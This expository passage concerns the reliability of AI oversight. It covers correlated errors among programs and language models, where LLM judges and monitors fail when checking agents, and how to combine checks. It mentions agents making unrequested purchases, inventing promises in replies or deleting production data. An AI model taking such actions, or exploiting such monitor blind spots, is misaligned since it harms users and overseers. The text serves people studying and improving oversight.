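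Engineers once hoped to get independence by having different people write the same program. In this approach, called N-version programming, several versions run side by side and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already passed several million tests.

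Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and some cases made eight programs fail. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. When asked which parts had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

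The experiment shows that writing programs separately does not guarantee independent errors, but it doesn't show how often errors would coincide in other programs. Nobody can measure that rate for very rare failures. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

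### Shared errors between language models

Language models have more in common than the students did, since their developers train them on overlapping text by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both answered wrongly. The two models often chose the same wrong answer, and pairs of more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

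Later studies found similar overlaps. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting doesn't reveal which one. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two companies also shared high-confidence errors.

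Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of judges contains. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

```
effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2
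```

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the votes by accuracy or by Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of such gaps. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those.

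Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the answer key and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. This problem matters less when checks agree on arithmetic or the contents of a database.

Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. In Gorbett and colleagues' main comparison, it lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' answers, choosing different developers raised that share slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an overseer learns more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

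In Habib and colleagues' access-control study, the check missed 5 of the 31 real errors. With a judge from another model family, it missed 7, including 4 of the original 5. If the misses had been independent, the two versions would have shared about one. Some of the overlap comes from the simple rules that both versions used, and 31 errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Asking one model several times adds even less. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from the same judge, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 cases in one category of fault, and in 32 of them the judge had flagged nothing in any of its three answers.

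### What a language-model judge contributes

A judge model given no written criteria has to rely on what it learned in training. Mughal and Bilal distinguish its verdicts from those based on a specification by whether anyone can inspect the description of correct behaviour. The judge may give a reason for its verdict, but the overseer can't look up the standard behind it or find out whether the judge will apply the same standard tomorrow. When Mohammadi reran one judge with the same prompt on newer serving software, the rate at which it flagged one kind of fault fell by 54 percentage points.

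The judge's unstated standard may also differ from the overseer's. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) used six sets of agent runs, each labelled under its own safety policy. Qwen3Guard-4B, a small model trained to detect harmful content, averaged 40.8% on a score that combines precision and recall for safe and unsafe runs. A coin toss would score about 50% if half the runs were unsafe. This is weak evidence about larger models, but it shows that a model trained on one safety standard can be nearly useless for applying another.

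A judge's published accuracy depends on who supplied the labels and what they saw. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had graduate students label 931 runs by phone agents, with two to four students per run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, and the students discussed their disagreements to settle the final label. The best judge matched 90.9% of the final labels. Because the students themselves disagreed this often, some of the remaining 9% may be their errors rather than the judge's.

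In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs using the same information as the judge, including the database changes. This is a fair test of whether the judge reasons as an expert would. But if the database doesn't show that a coat was faulty, the experts and the judge can agree on the wrong refund.

Written criteria seem to help. For *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge assessed runs against a list of requirements and agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100 runs, though each run had only one annotator. The phone study used other tasks and models, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the list.

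Judges do worse on harm that nobody asked them to look for in detail. Lù and colleagues also asked their judges whether a web agent had caused side effects, such as buying products that the user hadn't requested. When a judge built on GPT-4o mini flagged a run, experts agreed that it had a side effect only about 7% of the time. That model is now old, but the rarity of side effects would lower a newer model's precision too. When an agent added an invented promise to its reply, Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught one wording every time but three other wordings only once in 42 cases.

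Despite these weaknesses, a judge can be useful because it can read every action. In the earlier sampling example, human reviewers found only 7% of bad actions, mainly because they checked one action in ten. A judge that recognises half of the bad actions it reads would find 50%. A judge also needs no separate program for each task, and it can accept a correct result that a script would reject, such as a file saved under an unexpected but sensible name.

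Judging also uses fairly few tokens. In the phone study, a simple judge that looked at up to 48 screenshots used about 3,500 tokens per run. A more elaborate method used 21,900 with the same model and was no more accurate. In the hardest cases, one model erred mostly by failing good runs and another mostly by passing bad ones, so an overseer should choose a model according to which mistake does more harm.

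### Combining checks that answer different questions

Combining checks is most useful when each provides different information. For a refund, the payments table shows what happened, a sandbox trial shows what a proposed refund would change, and someone at the shop can say what outcome they wanted. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) similarly uses fixed programs to detect violations that tool calls or state changes reveal directly, and a language model for those that require interpreting the request or the meaning of an action.

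When checks answer different questions, the overseer should require a satisfactory answer to each one rather than follow the majority. The wrong $198 refund for the faulty coat would pass a check that the payment went through and a check that nobody altered the log, and would fail only the comparison with the returns policy. A majority rule would approve the refund by two to one, although neither of the passed checks tests whether the amount was right.

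Adding a second check often helps little when a good check already covers the same question. Suppose an agent takes 100 bad actions. In 50, it changes the wrong file or record, which a trial run in a sandbox can reveal. In the other 50, it does what it set out to do, but the user didn't want it done. A sandbox check with 90% recall on the first kind catches 45 actions. The table shows how many more the overseer would catch by adding another check.

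| Added check | Further bad actions caught |
|---|---|
| A second sandbox check with independent errors | 4.5 |
| A second sandbox check that misses 60% of what the first missed | 2 |
| A person who reviews every action and recognises 40% of the unwanted ones | 20 |

The person is a much less accurate check than the second sandbox but catches more, because no other check covers unwanted actions. If the person can review only one action in ten, chosen at random, the expected gain falls to 2, the same as for the second sandbox with correlated errors. Every added check also produces its own false alarms, which somebody has to deal with.

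Checks that test different things can still fail together if they use the same information. A rule against deleting production volumes and a trial run in a copied account may both depend on one label that marks a volume as staging. If the label is wrong, the rule allows the deletion and the trial shows no harm to any production service. An overseer can look for such dependencies in a test copy by changing one record at a time and noting which results change. If changing one label reverses both results, their agreement is not evidence that the label is correct.
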